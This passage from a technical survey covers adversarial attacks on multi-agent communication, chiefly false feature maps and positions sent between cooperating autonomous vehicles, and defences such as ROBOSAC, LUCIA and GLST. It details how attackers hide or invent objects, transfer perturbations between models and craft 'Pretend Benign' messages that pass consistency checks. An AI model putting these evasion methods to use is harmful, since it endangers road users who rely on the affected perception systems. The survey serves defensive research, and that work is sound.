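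Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found that with no attack, AME slightly raised the success rate in all eight combinations of task and communication method they tested. For example, T2MAC's success rate in StarCraft rose from 81.2% to 82.2%. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that honest messages overlap more in some tasks than in others, though none of these papers measured the overlap.

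The five-agent experiments were also an unfavourable test of AME's protection. With four incoming messages, the condition allows only one false message and subsets of size one. The attacker altered each message with probability 0.3. If the changes were independent, it would alter two or more of the four messages in 35% of steps, which breaks the assumption of an honest majority.

### Weighting messages by estimated reliability

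*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* proposes ADMAC, an active defence in which the receiver checks each message against what it already knows. For example, an agent that has searched a spot and found nothing can reject a report that the target is there.

The agent first computes a preference for every action from its own history. Each message adds further preferences, multiplied by a reliability weight between 0 and 1. If $b$ is the agent's own preference vector, $u_j$ the vector that message $j$ suggests and $w_j$ the message's weight, the total is

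$$v = b + \sum_j w_j u_j$$

and a softmax turns $v$ into action probabilities. Suppose an agent's own preferences for left and right are (1.0, 0.2). An honest message adds (0.5, 0) and a false one adds (−2, 2). With full weight on both, the total is (−0.5, 2.2), and the agent will probably go right. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is (1.25, 0.4), and it will probably go left.

The agent learns its policy without attacks. It then collects about 300,000 examples in which random values or gradient attacks have replaced some of the messages, and uses them to train the network that estimates reliability. A message counts as reliable if it favours the action the agent would most likely have taken without interference. Even a false message counts as reliable if it favours this action, because the aim is to protect the decision.

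ADMAC performed better overall than AME, adversarial training and undefended TarMAC across three tasks and four kinds of attack. A hypothetical estimator that classified every message correctly performed better still, so misjudged messages accounted for some of the remaining performance loss.

ADMAC also has trouble with information that only one agent has. A receiver that has never visited a location cannot check a report about it against its own experience, and the paper lists this as a limitation. Messages are most needed when they contain something the receiver does not know, so neither agreement among senders nor comparison with the receiver's own experience can fully replace a trustworthy source.

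AME limits how many votes a false message can affect, but ADMAC sets no fixed limit on a message's influence, because a large preference vector can still have a large effect when its weight is small. ADMAC also works only with discrete actions, while AME handles both discrete and continuous actions.

### Making the team less dependent on a few channels

DMAC, Ma and colleagues' decentralisation-oriented training method, closes important channels during training, before any attack. In StarCraft, communication frequency by their measure fell from 47.3 to 42.5 on T2MAC's busiest channel and rose from 8.2 to 15.2 on its quietest. The average barely changed, from 28.6 to 28.4.

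The table compares DMAC with AME when a trained attacker corrupts the messages of T2MAC teams. It gives the share of tasks completed.

| Task | No defence | AME | DMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 27.8% | 37.6% | 60.4% |
| Cooperative Navigation | 30.1% | 42.4% | 62.7% |
| Traffic Junction | 45.8% | 50.8% | 70.4% |
| Predator-Prey | 37.9% | 40.5% | 66.3% |

AME gained 2.6 to 12.3 points, far from the near-complete protection that Sun and colleagues found. One possible reason is that T2MAC agents choose whom to message, so a receiver may get only a few messages, and one or two false ones can make up half of them or more. DMAC's advantage is large, but its inventors ran the comparison, and their tests did not include ADMAC.

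The two defences might work well together, but Ma and colleagues tested them only as alternatives. DMAC encourages the team to spread information over more channels, which could give AME more of the overlap it needs.

### Stronger message formats and attackers that know the defence

Song and colleagues (2026) tried to make messages harder to distort. Their method, Herm, gives each object, attribute and value its own long vector and combines these vectors into a message. Vectors for different attributes are at right angles, while nearby values of the same attribute get similar vectors. This largely preserves the similarities and differences between messages under moderate noise. In one version of Hallway, their strongest FGSM attack reduced Herm's success rate only from 100% to 92.7%, but on a StarCraft map with five Zealots against an Ultralisk, it reduced the rate from 79.0% to 25.1%.

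On that map, the same attack reduced MAIC with AME from 77.8% to 6.2%. This is consistent with AME's proof, because the attack altered every message and left no clean subset for the vote.

Herm protects messages against distortion but not against a malicious sender who correctly encodes a false observation. It may even help such a sender, because receivers combining reports about the environment give more weight to observations that differ from their own. This weighting makes sense when teammates are honest, since differing observations then add new information. Song and colleagues tested noise and gradient attacks, so the effect of correctly encoded false observations remains unknown.

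An adaptive attacker optimises its messages against the defence in use. Sun and colleagues' learned attacker partly does this, because it trains on its victim's reward. But a false message that falls one vote short of changing the action has no effect on reward, so the attacker gets little guidance and may miss attacks that would work. A white-box attacker could instead count the votes and wait for steps where clean subsets disagree. Standen and colleagues' method, which uses gradients to choose which victim to attack and when, would be a natural starting point, but they tested it only on teams without a defence.

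An adaptive attacker against ADMAC would look for a message that the estimator rates as reliable and that recommends a bad action. It could search for both at once by computing gradients through the estimator. The ADMAC paper does not specify whether its gradient attacks did this. If they did not, ADMAC's measured advantage may shrink against an attacker that does. AME's limits on the chosen action would still hold against such an attacker if enough of the subsets are clean.

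## How a vehicle can corrupt the features it shares

The agents described so far learned from reward, but engineers usually train cooperative perception networks by supervised learning, on driving scenes labeled with the position of every object. The network outputs a list of detected objects, and a separate system decides how to drive. Researchers therefore measure the damage from a false message by the objects that the receiving vehicle misses, falsely detects or misplaces, rather than by lost reward.

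### From laser scan to detected objects

A vehicle could send its neighbours raw sensor data (early fusion) or a list of the objects it has detected (late fusion). Raw data takes a lot of bandwidth, while an object list leaves out weak evidence that two vehicles could have combined. Intermediate fusion shares a feature map instead, and *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) calls this the dominant approach.

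V2VNet, the system that Wang, Manivasagam and colleagues (2020), in *V2VNet*, built for self-driving cars, works in five steps:

1. **Encode.** Each vehicle divides its last five laser sweeps into cells about 16 cm wide. Convolutional layers turn them into a map seen from above, in which each location covers about 62 cm and holds a list of numbers.
2. **Send.** The vehicle compresses this map and broadcasts it to others within 70 metres, which takes an estimated 9 milliseconds.
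3. **Align.** The receiver corrects each map for the delay, then shifts and rotates it to match its own position and heading.
4. **Fuse.** A graph neural network averages the maps at each location, counting only vehicles whose field of view overlaps there. A learned gate controls how much of the average enters the receiver's own map.
5. **Decode.** Further layers turn the fused map into boxes with a position, size and heading, and forecast how each object will move over the next three seconds.

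The usual score is average precision (AP) at 0.7 overlap, which combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of real objects found. A perfect score is 100. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than 0.7 of the area the two cover together. For a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, a box of the right size placed 1 metre too far forward shares 8 of 12 square metres, or 0.67, so it counts as both a false detection and a missed object.

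On simulated scans of real traffic scenes, V2VNet scored 89.9 AP, while the same kind of detector scored 68.5 without sharing and 86.3 when vehicles shared finished boxes instead of features. Sharing raised AP by more than 60 points for objects that were completely or mostly hidden from the receiver, so messages help most with objects that the receiver can hardly check for itself.

### Hiding real objects and inventing false ones

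The founding study of attacks on shared features is the one that Tu and colleagues presented at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2021. One vehicle in each scene is a malicious sender. It encodes its scan $x_i$ honestly with the encoder $F$ and adds a perturbation before sending the map:

$$m' = F(x_i) + \delta, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le 0.1$$

So no number in the map may move by more than 0.1. The attack is white-box.

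Changes within this limit can add up because a feature map contains so many numbers. A map of the 200 by 80 metre area in the V2VNet tests has about 41,000 locations, each with its own list of numbers. Suppose 1,000 numbers affect the confidence in one box, each with a slope of size $s$. If the attacker moves each number by 0.1 in the harmful direction, the effects add up to $100s$. Uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 mostly cancels out, so its typical effect is about $1.8s$, or about 55 times smaller.

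To choose $\delta$, the attacker compares the receiver's output on the altered map with its output on the honest one, so it does not need the true positions of objects. The attacker uses one part of the loss to try to hide objects, by lowering the confidence where the honest map gives a confident detection, and the other to try to invent them, by raising the confidence that an object is present where the honest map gives only background.

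The loss also accounts for how detectors choose their final boxes. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for one car, then uses non-maximum suppression to keep the most confident box and discard its neighbours. An attacker who simply reverses the training loss lowers $\log p$, where $p$ is a box's confidence. The slope of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so if two boxes for the same car have confidence 0.9 and 0.2, the slopes are 1.1 and 5. The attack therefore acts mostly on the second box, which the detector would discard anyway.

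Tu and colleagues argue that the slope should instead grow with confidence. The function $-\log(1-p)$ does this, with slopes of 10 and 1.25 for the two boxes. To create false objects, they add a term that concentrates on one proposal in each neighbourhood, because one surviving box is enough. With two vehicles, their loss reduced AP to 7.6, compared with 20.8 for the reversed training loss.

### Reusing the last frame's perturbation

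The laser scanners produce ten frames per second, which leaves little time for a long search. The attacker therefore takes one gradient step per frame, starting from the perturbation it used in the frame before:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = H\big(\delta^{(t)}\big) - \alpha \nabla L_{adv}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $L_{adv}$ is the loss described above, and $H$ shifts and rotates the old perturbation to follow the attacker's movement. The attacker keeps the new perturbation within the limit of 0.1. A street changes little in the tenth of a second between frames, so a perturbation that hid a car in one frame is a good starting point for the next, and the attacker accumulates ten steps within a second.

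The table gives AP at 0.7 overlap when each scene has one malicious vehicle. In the middle column, the attacker takes one step in every frame but starts over each time.

| Vehicles in the scene | No attack | Fresh step in every frame | Perturbation reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 57.0 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 80.2 | 52.3 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 87.1 | 76.2 |

Reuse accounts for most of the damage in every row. Correcting for the attacker's movement with $H$ mattered much less. Without $H$, AP was slightly lower with two vehicles (7.2), unchanged with four and slightly higher with six (77.4). The correction therefore strengthened the attack only with six vehicles, although Tu and colleagues call it a modest improvement. It may matter so little because a car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 1 metre between frames, which is less than two locations on the map.

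The formula has the same timing problem as Ma and Li's grey-box attack, because the gradient depends on maps that the other vehicles send in the same frame. Ma and Li used messages from the previous step instead, and later attacks on vehicles can also use maps from earlier frames.

### How much one attacker costs the receiver

Uniform noise within the same limit did not affect detection, which is good evidence that the damage comes from how the attacker chooses its changes. In the T2MAC experiments, by contrast, random messages did nearly as much harm as a trained attacker's.

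A receiver without messages scored 68.5 in the V2VNet tests, but those tests used a different selection of frames, so the comparison is rough. Even so, if one of two or four vehicles is an attacker, the receiver would probably do better to ignore all messages, while with six vehicles sharing still seems to help on average.

The attack also worked on a different task, where several cameras, standing in for a fleet of drones, are pointed at a table with four to eight objects on it. With 15 gradient steps per scene, AP fell from about 66 to 0.4 with two cameras, and with six it was still only 13.8 under attack.

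AP does not separate hidden objects from invented or misplaced ones, and it gives a missed car far behind the receiver the same weight as one directly ahead. No vehicle in these experiments drives using what it detects. In Standen and colleagues' terms, the attack clearly succeeds in changing the receiver's output, but its impact on safety is unknown.

Tu and colleagues also tested several attackers at once. Cooperating attackers optimise their perturbations together, while attackers working independently each assume that every other message is honest.

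| Malicious vehicles | 4 vehicles in total | 5 in total | 6 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.3 | 65.0 | 76.2 |
| 2, separate | 39.0 | 52.0 | 64.0 |
| 2, cooperating | 28.3 | 41.3 | 54.5 |
| 3, separate | 24.3 | 38.2 | 51.6 |
| 3, cooperating | 12.1 | 22.8 | 35.1 |

Two cooperating attackers have nearly as much effect as three separate ones in every column. *Malicious Agent Detection for Robust Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception* (2023) likewise found that detection clearly got worse as malicious vehicles replaced benign ones, whether or not the attackers cooperated.

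### Dilution by fusion

Dilution, as in CommNet, accounts for part of the protection in larger groups. If one sender changes a number in its map by $d$, the average of $N$ maps changes by $d/N$. With $d = 0.1$, the average changes by 0.05 for two maps, 0.025 for four and about 0.017 for six. If three of four vehicles are attackers and all change the same number by 0.1 in the same direction, the average changes by 0.075.

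Dilution does not fully explain why larger groups withstand the attack better. When half of the vehicles are malicious and cooperate, they can move the average by 0.05 whatever the group's size, yet AP under attack rises from 7.6 with two vehicles to 28.3 with four and 35.1 with six. Additional honest vehicles probably also provide clearer views of objects, which makes those objects harder to erase.

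Dilution at a given location also depends on how many vehicles' maps cover it, because V2VNet averages only over vehicles whose views overlap there. If six vehicles share a street but only the attacker covers a side road that the receiver wants to enter, the four honest senders do not dilute the attacker's perturbation on that road.

The choice of fusion rule affects robustness considerably. Tu and colleagues compared a plain mean of all the maps with three versions of V2VNet's graph network. The standard version uses a mean inside its gated update, and the other two replace that mean with a median or a smoothed "soft" median. Every attacked scene contains one malicious vehicle.

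| Fusion rule | Clean, 2 / 4 / 6 vehicles | Attacked, 2 / 4 / 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 82.1 / 89.3 / 92.4 | 0.9 / 12.9 / 41.8 |
| Graph network, mean | 82.2 / 89.9 / 92.9 | 7.6 / 52.3 / 76.2 |
| Graph network, median | 82.1 / 87.1 / 90.8 | 12.8 / 67.7 / 86.3 |
| Graph network, soft median | 82.2 / 89.7 / 92.5 | 21.5 / 61.4 / 85.0 |

When the vehicles' features were fused with a plain mean, shifting each fused number by at most 0.017 was enough to reduce AP from 92.4 to 41.8 with six vehicles. The graph network does much better under attack, possibly because its gate lets the receiver keep more of its own map, and it loses almost no AP in clean scenes.

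The median is even more robust with four or six vehicles, but it loses more than 2 points when nobody attacks. Suppose one number in the map indicates a pedestrian, and its values in the four maps are 0, 0, 0 and 1 because only one vehicle can see the pedestrian. The mean is 0.25, which a trained network can learn to detect, but the median is 0, which removes the pedestrian from the combined map. The soft median loses less than half a point in clean scenes and keeps most of the protection, so it looks like the best compromise of the four.

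The improvement with only two vehicles is harder to explain, because a median cannot filter out the attacker's values without a majority of honest maps. Differences between separately trained networks may account for the improvement.

The median's advantage may also be partly an artefact of the attack. When the attacker's number is not the middle one, a small change to it does not change the median, so the gradient is zero and the attacker does not learn which way to push. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, found a related problem in three newer systems, where the gradient of the hiding loss was zero for over 99% of the numbers in the attacker's message. A network they trained in advance to generate perturbations did more damage to these systems than 500 gradient steps per frame. It is not known whether such a generator would also defeat median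 fusion in V2VNet.

### Why attacks transfer badly between models

An attacker without the receiver's network could train a substitute, compute a perturbation on it, and send that perturbation in the hope that it also works on the real network. Although Tu and colleagues gave their substitute the same architecture and training data as the receiver's network, the transferred attack reduced AP only from 82.2 to 81.3 with two vehicles.

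Attacks on images transfer between networks more easily than attacks on feature maps, because every image classifier takes pixels as input, while the numbers in a feature map mean different things in different networks. For example, one network may learn to mark a car with a high value in channel 5, and an equally good network may mark it with a low value in channel 12. Lowering channel 5 then stops the first network from detecting the car but has no effect on the second.

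To improve transfer, Tu and colleagues trained the substitute to produce features that look like the victim's. A third network, the discriminator $D$, learns to tell real feature maps from the substitute's, while the substitute's encoder $F'$ learns to fool it:

$$\min_{F', G'} \max_D\; L_{task}(x) + \beta\big[\log D(F(x)) + \log\big(1 - D(F'(x))\big)\big]$$

Here $G'$ is the substitute's fusion and decoding network, $L_{task}$ is its ordinary detection loss and $\beta$ is a small weight. With this alignment, the attack reduced AP to 72.5, still far above the white-box result of 7.6. Alignment helped more on the camera task, reducing AP from 66.2 to 42.6. The method also requires genuine feature maps from the victim's system, so an outsider who cannot read the traffic cannot use it.

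Poor transfer protects less than it seems to, because vehicles can cooperate only if they can use each other's features. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception* (2022) fed one detector, V2X-ViT, with features from vehicles that ran different models. Even with no attacker present, its AP dropped to 26.7 and 34.5 in two such settings, far below that of a vehicle on its own. Most systems avoid this by giving all vehicles the same model. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a malicious member of the group then has full access to the receiver's detector. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) still assumes a common model and the same goals of hiding and inventing objects.

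### Fleets with different models

Newer systems let vehicles with different models cooperate by translating between their features. HEAL trains each new encoder to match a shared feature space. *STAMP* (2025) adds small adapter networks to existing models, but one of the four agents in its tests still did worse with partners than alone. UniTrans uses a transformer as a general translator, and CodeFilling replaces features with entries from a shared codebook.

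Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a perturbation generator on each system and tested it on the others. They allowed much larger changes than Tu and colleagues did. Each number could change by up to the receiver's own value at the same place, or by up to the map's average if that was larger. The figures are AP at 0.5 overlap, a more lenient score, in simulated scenes.

| Source of the perturbation | HEAL | STAMP | CodeFilling | UniTrans |
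|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.6 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Random noise | 74.4 | 71.6 | 87.3 | 86.6 |
| Generator trained on HEAL | 20.0 | 7.2 | 85.5 | 56.4 |
| Generator trained on STAMP | 20.4 | 6.3 | 84.7 | 65.6 |
| Generator trained on CodeFilling | 15.9 | 10.9 | 70.9 | 80.0 |
| Generator trained on UniTrans | 15.5 | 12.6 | 86.3 | 12.8 |

Every generator worked on both HEAL and STAMP, and two did more damage to HEAL than HEAL's own generator did. Tu and colleagues' finding that attacks barely transfer without alignment therefore does not hold for all systems. The generators probably transfer because each one takes the feature maps on the channel as input and fits its perturbation to them. When Wang, Liu and colleagues computed perturbations by gradient steps on another system and replayed them on HEAL, its AP fell only to 56.8. The larger budget must also help, since random noise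 alone harms both systems.

CodeFilling was much more robust. As with RIAL's symbols, a change to a feature has no effect unless it is large enough to select a different code. Wang, Liu and colleagues also ran the test that is missing for RIAL, swapping valid codes with no limit on how many could change. AP fell only to 68.6, so a small budget does not explain the robustness in this case. However, the receiver had its own laser scanner and its partner had only cameras. A receiver that depended more on its partner might lose more AP.

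### Training the detector under attack

If engineers know what kind of attack to expect, they can train the detector on attacked examples. For every training scene, Tu and colleagues computed a new perturbation of one vehicle's map and adjusted the network's parameters $\theta$ to detect the labelled objects anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon} L_{task}\big(G(F(x_0), \dots, F(x_i) + \delta, \dots, F(x_N))\big)\right]$$

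This removed almost all of the damage. With two vehicles, AP under attack rose from 7.6 to 83.4, and clean AP rose from 82.2 to 82.6. On the camera task, AP under attack rose from 0.6 to 66.0.

In the vehicle experiment, the retrained detector scored higher under attack than without one (83.4 against 82.6), so the attack was evidently no longer finding harmful changes. The detector may have become robust, but the attacker took only one gradient step per frame and may have missed changes that a longer search would find. The camera result is more reassuring, because the attacker there took 15 steps and still lowered AP by only about 1 point.

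Adversarial training did not help in Sun and colleagues' FoodCollector experiments, where the attacker could change messages by any amount. Here the attacker can change each number in one feature map by at most 0.1, so the training examples cover far more of the possible attacks. The detector also learns from labels that give the right answer for every scene, which is more informative than reward.

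Protection weakens when the real threat exceeds the one in training. This table gives AP for four vehicles, with cooperating attackers.

| Attackers in training | No attacker in the test | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 |
| 2 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.5 |

A detector trained against one attacker loses about 15 points when three attack. Training against three lowers clean AP by only 0.4 points, so it would be sensible to train against more attackers than seem likely.

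Other mismatches between the attackers in training and deployment are harder to prepare for. In these tests, both could change each number by at most 0.1. Li and colleagues object that adversarial training adds computation and fails against attackers not included in the training. They prefer to compare the receiver's detections with and without randomly chosen teammates, an approach related to AME's voting over subsets.

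An attacker could also falsify the encoder's input instead of its output. For example, it could delete a pedestrian from its laser scan and encode the edited scan with the shared encoder. The resulting map would look like an honest map of an empty street and could differ from the true one by far more than 0.1 where the pedestrian stood. Training against small perturbations gives no assurance against this attack. A receiver could detect the omission only if it or another honest vehicle could see the same spot.

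## Attacks on cooperative perception under road conditions

Tu and colleagues studied an attacker who knew the receiver's network, and a receiver that fused all incoming messages without checking them. On a road, the attacker has a tenth of a second per frame, may not know the receiver's model, and has to account for moving vehicles. The receiver may also check a message before using it.

Researchers test these constraints on driving scenes recorded in advance. The OPV2V and V2XSet datasets come from simulators and have up to seven cooperating vehicles. V2V4Real was recorded on real streets with two vehicles, and V2X-Real was recorded on real streets with two vehicles and two roadside units.

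### A tenth of a second per frame

A false message that takes longer than 100 milliseconds to compute arrives too late for its frame. Wang and colleagues used a trained generator to attack mixed-model fleets in simulation, and timed it on an embedded computer of the kind a vehicle could carry. Searching for a perturbation with 500 gradient steps took 2.3 to 28.6 seconds per frame. The generator took 2 milliseconds, after 6 to 16 minutes of training.

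The attacker also has to work with maps from earlier frames. In one test on OPV2V, Wang and colleagues computed each perturbation from one frame and added it to the next. Against HEAL, this delay raised AP from 20.1 to only 20.9 under the generator's attack, but from 37.2 to 47.1 under a 50-step gradient search, so the search lost much more of its effect. The generator alters a wider area around each object, which probably makes a tenth of a second of movement matter less. Longer delays remain largely untested. In a test with data five frames old, the old data only set the limit on the perturbation's size, and the generator still worked from the current frame.

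Delay also reduces detection accuracy when every partner is honest. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on OPV2V with V2VNet fusion. AP at 0.7 overlap fell from 80 to 75 when messages arrived one frame late, and to 64 when they arrived two frames late. A vehicle on its own scores about 57, judging by tests in which a defence rejected every partner. A man-in-the-middle could therefore remove about 70% of the benefit of cooperation just by delaying messages by two frames (0.2 seconds), unless the receiver corrected for the delay.

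An attacker can also slow down the receiver by sending features that take longer to process. Wang and colleagues mention such attacks; CP-FREEZER is one example. A feature map that triggers many candidate boxes could have this effect, because the detector compares overlapping boxes before it discards duplicates. Ten times as many boxes can mean a hundred times as many comparisons.

### Unknown models and real streets

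A generator trained on one system often works on another, as the simulated tests on HEAL and STAMP showed. It can also work when the attacker's vehicle has an encoder the generator was not trained on. Wang and colleagues trained a generator on HEAL with a camera-equipped attacker, then used it unchanged with two other kinds of attacking vehicle. AP fell from 91.5 to 10.4 when the attacker had a laser scanner and from 92.9 to 29.2 when it had a different camera network. The shared feature space that lets new vehicles join a HEAL fleet probably also lets the attack transfer between them.

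They then trained new generators on V2X-Real, each with full access to the target system during training. The table gives AP for vehicles at 0.5 overlap when the attacker is a roadside unit with a laser scanner. GenComm sends a small two-channel map from which the receiver regenerates full features.

| System | No attack | Random noise | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 74.4 | 71.3 | 29.0 |
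| STAMP | 72.0 | 71.7 | 34.0 |
| CodeFilling | 74.6 | 74.5 | 70.9 |
| GenComm | 77.1 | 76.6 | 15.3 |
| UniTrans | 74.6 | 74.3 | 8.9 |

AP fell less on real scans than in simulation for every system except GenComm. HEAL lost 45 points instead of 67, and STAMP lost 38 instead of 84. GenComm did much worse on real scans than in simulation, where the generator reduced its AP only from 88.0 to 76.8. The reason for this difference is unclear. CodeFilling again resisted the attack well.

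Replacing the attacker's message with zeros changed AP by at most 1.1 points in the systems tested. The HEAL receiver therefore lost 45 points by using messages from a partner whose honest messages barely affected its AP. These tests are strong evidence that one attacker can ruin detection on real data, but they don't show whether cooperation would have helped the fleet without an attack.

An attacker who can train only in a simulator does much worse. Wang and colleagues could test this only on GenComm, the one system whose messages had the same format in both datasets. A generator trained on simulated OPV2V data reduced GenComm's AP on V2X-Real from 77.1 to 74.4, whereas one trained on the real scans reduced it to 15.3. Transfer between systems also weakened in one direction, from CodeFilling to HEAL. Under attack by a generator trained on CodeFilling, HEAL scored 15.9 in simulation but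 65.8 on V2X-Real.

Lin and colleagues studied what they call a zero-query attack, in which the attacker never sees the receiver's network or its detections. They combined two detector types with three fusion rules to get six models. For each test, they held one model out as the victim and computed perturbations that worked on the other five. Computing the perturbations took up to 5.7 seconds per frame, so they also trained a faster version that predicts where to make changes and assembles them from stored patterns. The faster version takes 40 to 56 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card.

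With V2VNet fusion on OPV2V, the slow version of the attack reduced average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.7 from 85 to 54, and the fast version reduced it to 56. On V2V4Real, a dataset recorded on real streets, the slow version reduced it from 30 to 17 and the fast version to 11.

The victims are only partly unseen, because each victim's detector type and fusion rule appear among the five practice models and only the combination is new. With one defence in place, the average loss was 25 points when the attacker practised on three models that all had a different detector type from the victim's, compared with 33 points for a mixed set of three.

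The fast version also reads the receiver's feature map from the channel. An attacker with only its own map and the vehicles' positions caused a loss of 12 points instead of 29, and the same defence accepted it 37% of the time instead of 98%. The attack therefore depends on every vehicle in the fleet broadcasting its features to the others, although an insider with valid credentials would receive them anyway.

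### False positions

A receiver aligns an incoming map with its own using the position and heading that the sender reports. If the reported heading is wrong by 1 degree, a car 40 metres away appears 0.7 metres to one side of its true position. For a car 2 metres wide, the shifted box and the true one have an intersection over union of only 0.48, which is below even the lenient 0.5 threshold.

AdvGPS, a 2024 attack by Lin and colleagues, searches for the false positions that do the most harm. They tested it with access to the victim's model. On V2V4Real, it reduced AP at 0.5 overlap from 53 to 15, a larger drop than any of the attacks on feature maps caused on that dataset. On OPV2V, the damage depended on the fusion rule. AP fell from 91 to 59 with V2VNet but only from 90 to 86 with AttFusion, which combines maps by attention.

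Ordinary positioning errors do similar harm. With random position errors of 0.2 metres (standard deviation) and only honest partners, AP at 0.7 overlap fell from 80 to 59, barely above what a vehicle achieves alone. But when Wang and colleagues attacked HEAL, errors of 0.2 metres and 0.2 degrees barely changed the attack's effect or HEAL's clean AP at 0.5 overlap. The two studies used different systems and thresholds, so it is hard to say how much such errors would harm a real fleet.

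A receiver that has the sender in view can directly check the sender's reported position, but it can't directly check a feature map that describes the far side of a building.

### Comparing a message with the receiver's own view

A receiver can check whether a partner's report agrees with what it sees itself. ROBOSAC, a method from Li and colleagues, draws random groups of partners, runs the detector with each group's maps, and accepts a group if the result is close enough to the receiver's own detections. If two of five partners are malicious, a random pair has a 30% chance of containing no malicious partners, and ten draws have a 97% chance of including at least one such pair.

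Lin and colleagues tested ROBOSAC and a second check, FLD, which compares partners' features. The table gives AP at 0.7 overlap on OPV2V with V2VNet fusion. The acceptance columns show how often the malicious sender passed the check.

| Attack | AP without a defence | Accepted by ROBOSAC | Accepted by FLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | – | – |
| Gradient search (PGD) | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Tu and colleagues' attack | 23 | 0% | 0% |
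| False position (AdvGPS) | 42 | 76.2% | 0% |
| Pretend Benign, white-box | 42 | 100% | 100% |
| Pretend Benign, zero-query | 54 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Pretend Benign, zero-query, fast | 56 | 100% | 97.6% |

Both checks, ROBOSAC and FLD, always reject the two most damaging attacks, which try to hide or invent objects everywhere, including in plain view of the receiver. Under these attacks, the receiver scored 76 with ROBOSAC and 80 with FLD. The ideal score with the attacker removed is also 80, so ROBOSAC probably rejected some honest messages too. Lin and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for either check on its own.

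Pretend Benign, an attack the same group introduced in 2025, concentrates its changes to the map where the receiver is unsure or sees nothing, and keeps the map consistent with the receiver's view where that view is clear. It does less damage than the cruder attacks. The zero-query versions reduce AP to about the level of a vehicle on its own, so on this measure they remove the benefit of cooperation without doing much further harm. The mistakes may still differ, since a vehicle on its own would not detect objects that a partner invented.

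All these checks are weakest where the receiver's view is blocked, which is also where cooperation is most useful. Suppose a parked van hides a stretch of pavement from the receiver, and a partner on the other side falsely reports that it is empty when a pedestrian is there. The receiver has no data of its own to contradict the report. It also cannot disprove an invented car behind the van, whereas an invented car in the open would have no laser points to support it.

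An honest partner can look more suspicious than a malicious one because it reports things that the receiver has not seen. This may explain why AttFusion did worse with the ROBOSAC defence than with no defence under the white-box Pretend Benign attack. AP at 0.5 overlap was 62 without a defence and 46 with ROBOSAC, which accepted the attacker in 99.7% of cases and presumably excluded honest partners.

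Wang and colleagues measured the same weakness object by object. They ran their generator against ROBOSAC and against LUCIA, which gives less weight to partners whose features are outliers. The table shows the share of previously detected objects on OPV2V that the receiver missed under attack.

| System and defence | All objects missed | Objects only partners can see missed | False detections per frame |
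|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL, no defence | 75.6% | 89.1% | 2.6 |
| HEAL, ROBOSAC | 26.2% | 85.5% | 4.4 |
| HEAL, LUCIA | 40.4% | 69.1% | 5.5 |
| STAMP, no defence | 91.2% | 88.0% | 2.2 |
| STAMP, ROBOSAC | 15.4% | 97.8% | 5.5 |
| STAMP, LUCIA | 32.5% | 66.3% | 5.6 |

Without an attack, both systems make 4.2 false detections per frame. ROBOSAC appears effective in the first column of results but nearly useless in the second. Objects that only partners can see made up at most about a sixth of the total in the STAMP test, so missing them barely changes an overall score. For these objects, ROBOSAC did worse than no defence, probably because rejecting a partner also discards everything that only this partner saw. The receiver can therefore miss a pedestrian behind a van by rejecting a true message as well as by accepting a false one. With LUCIA, the receiver detected more of these objects but also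 made more false detections.

The attack on HEAL also caused losses that look avoidable. Without a defence, it erased 39% of the objects visible only to the receiver's own scanner. A receiver would keep most of these objects if it ran its detector once without messages and never let a partner delete what that run found.

### When attention increases a liar's influence

Some systems direct partners towards the places the receiver cannot check. In Where2comm, vehicles save bandwidth by sending only the parts of the map that seem most informative, and a receiver can request the areas where it is unsure. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, explain how this can favour an attacker. At each location $x$, the receiver weights partner $j$'s message by

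$$w_j(x) = a_j(x)\, C_j(x)$$

where $a_j$ is an attention weight and $C_j$ is the confidence map computed from the sender's own features. If two partners have equal attention weights, one with a confidence of 0.9 has three times the influence of one with 0.3. A false object with high confidence can therefore outweigh an honest partner's report that the place looks empty. A TarMAC sender can raise its influence through its signature in a similar way. Sparse messages also overlap less, which leaves fewer places where the receiver can compare partners.

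*From Threat to Trust* (USENIX Security 2025) presented SOMBRA, an attack on attention-based fusion, and LUCIA, a defence. LUCIA judges partners by the distances between their features, but He and colleagues argue that this fails when several senders lie, because malicious maps that resemble each other can make one another look more normal.

Their own defence, GLST, gives each partner three trust scores. The first measures how far the partner's whole map is from everyone else's, the second measures deviations at selected locations, and the third compares the spatial pattern at those locations with the receiver's own. The receiver adds the scores with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, scales the totals so that they sum to one across all vehicles, and multiplies each partner's attention weight by its scaled total.

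He and colleagues tested it on OPV2V with attackers that knew the whole model but computed their perturbations separately. With four attackers using Pretend Benign, AP at 0.3 overlap was 69, while ROBOSAC and LUCIA degraded severely. Without an attack, AP was 91 at the stricter 0.5 threshold, so it was at least that high at 0.3. Keeping a score of 69 is a considerable achievement because OPV2V has at most seven vehicles per frame, so four attackers can outnumber the honest partners. Attackers that planned their messages together might do more damage, as they did in Tu and colleagues' experiments.

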